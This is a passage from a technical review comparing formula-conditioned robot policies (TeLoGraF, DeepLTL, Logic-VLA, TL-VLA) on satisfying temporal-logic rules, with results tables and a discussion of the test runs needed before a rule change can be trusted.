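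In one simulation, the robot had to visit either of two moving chargers at least once in every window of 90 steps. It met this requirement in 99.56 per cent of cases throughout training. When the task also included two randomly moving targets with fixed time windows, the rate was 95.2 per cent. Most violations were late arrivals.

A theorem limits the delay to ε/γ steps, where ε is the amount by which the optimisation relaxed its condition and γ sets how fast b may shrink. But nothing limits ε in advance, so the designer learns the bound only after the run. The proof also omits the disturbance from the rate of change of b. The simulated robots can immediately move in any direction, so the results don't cover machines that need time to turn or brake.

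Since b depends only on the formula and on current positions and speeds, a designer could replace the formula without retraining the policy. Yüksel and colleagues did not test this; they trained a separate policy for each of their two formulas.

### Turning a formula into an input

A formula-conditioned policy takes the formula as an input along with the state, so its input for a wet robot at the junction depends on whether the drying rule is in force. The 200 old recordings and the 50 new ones therefore no longer conflict.

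Meng and Fan (2025), in *TeLoGraF*, trained such policies for STL. They first turn the formula into a tree. For example,

F_[0,10] charger ∧ G_[0,10] ¬lava

has "and" at the top, with F and G below it. "Charger" is below F, "not" is below G, and "lava" is below "not". Each of these six nodes gets eight numbers: the type of operator, the start and end of its time interval, the three coordinates and the size of the region it refers to, and a mark that identifies the left side of an "until".

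A graph neural network then updates each node's numbers using those of its children. After one round, the F node carries information about the charger as well as its own deadline. Information about the lava takes three rounds to reach the top. The network then pools all the nodes into one vector of 256 numbers, which becomes an input to the policy.

Meng and Fan argue that a graph network can give different vectors to any two formulas with different trees. The argument requires enough rounds, and their network has four hidden layers. In a task of visiting A, B, C and D in order,

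F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ F D)))

D is seven levels below the top, so no node combines information about A and D before the final pooling. Different vectors are also not enough on their own, because the policy still has to learn which behaviour each one requires.

The training data pair formulas with runs that satisfy them. The formulas come from four templates: reach one region, reach some combination of regions, visit regions in a fixed order, or visit certain regions only after others. The formulas can also include obstacles. For each of five simulated robots, the researchers generated 40,000 formulas and two runs per formula. A solver produced the runs for three of the robots. For the two robots in mazes, the researchers first planned a run through the regions and then chose time intervals that the run satisfied.

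The policy generates a whole run at once by flow matching, which refines random numbers step by step, much as a diffusion policy does. At test time, it generates 1,024 runs, and a program keeps the one with the highest robustness.

This final check is valuable for safety. A positive score shows that the planned run satisfies the formula, provided the program has the correct locations for the regions and the robot can follow the plan. If all the scores are negative, the robot can stay still, but the designer can't tell whether the task is impossible or the policy failed to find a solution.

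### How TeLoGraF compares with solving each formula afresh

For a simulated car, at least one of the 1,024 runs satisfied the formula for 97 per cent of the training formulas, but for only 45 per cent of new formulas from the same templates. Most of the networks did well on new formulas from the one-region template. On the other three templates, success was relatively low for the car, a robot arm and a robot that can move in any direction.

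The policy's main advantage is speed. On the arm, a version with fewer generation steps was 123.6 times as fast as a gradient-based solver and 60.7 times as fast as a sampling-based one, both of which plan from scratch for each formula. The policy also satisfied more formulas than either solver.

However, the arm's training runs came from the same kind of gradient-based solver, which had to handle 40,000 formulas before training. Training then took 6 to 24 hours on one graphics processor. With this work included, the policy saves computing time only after tens of thousands of new formulas, so it makes more sense for a robot that needs a new plan immediately.

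The policy is also sensitive to how a formula is written. Meng and Fan repeated parts of formulas without changing their meaning, for example turning A ∧ B into A ∧ B ∧ B, and success fell as they added repetitions. It fell less for graph networks than for networks that read the formula as a sequence of symbols. A correct solver might take longer on the repetitive version, but any plan it returned would still satisfy the formula.

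### Following steps from the automaton

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) uses reinforcement learning, so it needs no demonstrations. Its policy receives a list of steps, not the formula itself. Each step has labels to reach and labels to avoid on the way. The robot trains on random lists, which become longer as it improves. It gets a reward of 1 for completing a list and −1 for reaching a label it should have avoided.

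For a new formula, a program builds its Büchi automaton and finds the paths that lead to a cycle through an accepting state. Each path becomes a list of steps. A network trained to predict the reward scores the lists, and the robot follows the highest-scoring one until the automaton changes state.

On the grid, a wet robot would receive the list "reach the carpet, avoiding lava and the charger, then reach the charger, avoiding lava and water". If the owner drops the drying rule, the list becomes "reach the charger, avoiding lava", and the policy needs no new training.

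The robot's first list follows the only path from "dry", which goes directly to "charged correctly" because the search for paths does not return to an automaton state it has already left. Taken literally, the list requires the robot to reach the charger without entering water, which is impossible on this map. Jackermeier and Abate also found such lists too restrictive, so they tell the robot to avoid a label only if reaching it would lower the predicted reward by at least a set amount. Since there is no dry route, getting wet does not lower the reward, and a robot with accurate predictions can go through the water.

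After 15 million training steps in each of three simulated worlds, the policy completed 16 complex formulas it had not been trained on, with success rates of 86 to 100 per cent. One earlier method's success rates ranged from 7 to 100 per cent and another's from 0 to 100. TGPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, needs roughly 50 to 200 million steps for each new formula. The robots and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why a designer who expects frequent changes might prefer to train once.

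New rules can refer only to facts used in training. If the robot was never trained to reach or avoid the corridor as a labelled place, it needs more training before it can obey the closure. It also needs a labelling function while it runs, to track the automaton's state. Discounting later rewards can make it favour quick routes over safer ones.

### Adding a formula to a language instruction

*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a VLA an STL formula in addition to its usual instruction. For example, the instruction might tell a drone which places to visit, and the formula might limit its height. The paper assumes that the two don't conflict, so its method does not address a rule that makes the task impossible.

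The formula again becomes a graph, which an encoder based on TeLoGraF's turns into a vector. This version leaves out the positions of objects, and in the experiments every condition is a threshold on one of the drone's coordinates. The researchers first train the encoder to help predict the robustness of recorded flights. They then convert its output into extra inputs for the VLA π0.5, placed after the images and the instruction.

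A program makes training pairs by checking 3,000 recorded flights against a large set of random formulas. One flight can be a correct example for several formulas, so this produced 8,886 examples without new flights. The policy first learns to imitate these examples, then trains on 13,494 pairs of flights with the same instruction and similar starting conditions. In each pair, only one flight satisfies the formula, and training moves the policy towards that flight.

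Reusing old recordings this way works only if some already satisfy the new rule. Every expert run on the grid passes through the corridor, so checking those runs against more formulas would never produce an example that avoids it.

The table gives the share of simulated flights that satisfied the formula and the share that completed the instruction. "New numbers" means formulas with familiar structures but new thresholds and times.

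| Policy | Training formulas: formula / task | New numbers: formula / task | New structures: formula / task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the formula | 41.3% / 90.5% | 50.0% / 93.9% | 56.8% / 89.3% |
| Imitation only | 61.7% / 87.2% | 59.5% / 91.2% | 64.5% / 85.2% |
| Imitation plus a robustness term | 76.2% / 68.5% | 71.1% / 75.9% | 77.5% / 68.6% |
| The same with twice the weight | 78.8% / 45.0% | 72.1% / 47.4% | 81.8% / 42.0% |
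| Logic-VLA | 82.0% / 89.0% | 74.8% / 92.2% | 82.0% / 87.5% |

Logic-VLA raised satisfaction of the formula by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points over the policy that ignores it, and lowered task success by at most 1.8 points. Training directly for higher robustness reduced task success far more, which is a good reason to use the paired flights.

The absolute satisfaction rates are still low for a safety rule. When the formula contained new numbers, one flight in four broke it, and the worst missed a threshold by 3.79, presumably in metres. Wang and colleagues do not report how many flights both satisfied the formula and completed the task, but for new numbers the share must lie between 67.0 and 74.8 per cent.

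Many formulas were easy to satisfy by accident, since a policy that ignored them still satisfied them about half the time. Logic-VLA had about 69 per cent fewer violations than that policy on training formulas, 50 per cent fewer on formulas with new numbers and 58 per cent fewer on those with new structures.

The test formulas are similar to the training ones. All come from 90 structures that combine "eventually" and "always" with "and" and "or". Training covered 87 of these, and the test of new structures used 49 formulas from the other three. The policy that ignores the formula also had its highest score on the new structures, so the higher score there doesn't mean that they are easier to learn. The encoder has no node for "until", so a designer would have to spell out the cases for each time step to express a rule like the drying rule.

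A simpler alternative is to write the formula into the instruction as text. With the same two training stages, this satisfied 66.5 per cent of training formulas and 70.1 per cent of those with new numbers. Using the graph instead raises the rate for new numbers by less than five percentage points. The tests updated the drone's position directly in the simulator, so they don't show whether a real drone could fly the same paths.

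### Replacing the instruction with a formula

*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes the language instruction. Its policy, TL-VLA, receives camera images, the robot's state and a graph of the formula. The graph identifies the objects in each condition and preserves the order of the operators, and the images show where the objects are.

Programs build the graphs from the task definitions in existing robot benchmarks, so each demonstration comes with a formula. A first round of training on robot data teaches the model to predict actions from the images and the graph. It also makes part of the graph's representation more similar to that of the matching English instruction. After this stage, the policy no longer needs the instruction.

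The test closest to a rule change uses 128 new formulas for a simulated arm, drawn from the same four template families as in *TeLoGraF*. Each policy generates up to 256 runs per formula and succeeds if at least one run satisfies the formula.

| Policy | 1 run | 8 runs | 256 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language instruction | 4.17% | 16.15% | 36.98% |
| Formula, without the extra training | 14.84% | 29.17% | 48.44% |
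| TL-VLA | 18.75% | 39.32% | 59.64% |

TL-VLA scored 59.6 per cent, against 37.0 per cent for the language policy. About half of this gain remains without the extra training, so that half comes from using the formula and its encoder. But the English instructions could leave out details that the formulas stated, such as the order of the steps, so the result does not show that formulas beat equally precise English. On another benchmark, where the robot carries out up to five household-style subtasks in a row, TL-VLA completed 3.8 on average, compared with 3.5 for the language policy and 2.7 for the formula policy without the extra training.

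With a single run, TL-VLA succeeds only 18.75 per cent of the time. To benefit from 256 runs, a real robot would have to try them in an accurate simulator and choose a successful one before moving. If every formula had the same 18.75 per cent chance on each independent run, eight runs would be enough in 81 per cent of cases, but the measured figure is 39 per cent. The policy must therefore be fairly reliable on some formulas and almost always fail on others.

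The results by template fit this explanation. With 256 runs, TL-VLA solved every task with one region, 87 per cent of tasks with a fixed order, 53 per cent of tasks in which some regions had to come before others, and 39 per cent of tasks that combined several goals.

TL-VLA also has no memory of earlier observations. The graph stays the same throughout a run and does not mark completed steps, so the policy must infer its progress from the current images. This often works, since a bowl's new position shows that the robot has moved it. On ten tasks with several stages, TL-VLA succeeded in 65 per cent of trials, compared with 45 per cent for the language policy. But if the cameras on the grid don't show whether the robot is wet, a policy of this kind can't determine which way to turn at the junction, even though it has been given the drying rule.

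### Testing the one formula that matters

These success rates are averages over many formulas, but a designer who changes a rule has only one new formula. An average of 75 per cent could mean that the policy satisfies each formula in three quarters of its runs, or that it always satisfies three quarters of the formulas and never satisfies the rest. In the second case, the new formula could be in either group.

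The designer can find out by testing the policy on the new formula. A new rule requires no retraining, but to claim a violation probability below 1 per cent, the designer again needs 299 runs without a violation. These runs are easy to do in a simulator, but on a real arm they would take almost four days per rule at Cowling's pace.

If the rule has to take effect sooner, the designer needs protection that doesn't depend on the policy. A shield or barrier filter computed from the same formula can enforce its safety rules immediately if the model is accurate and the labels are correct. Meng and Fan recommend such a filter, or a backup policy, for any real use of their method.
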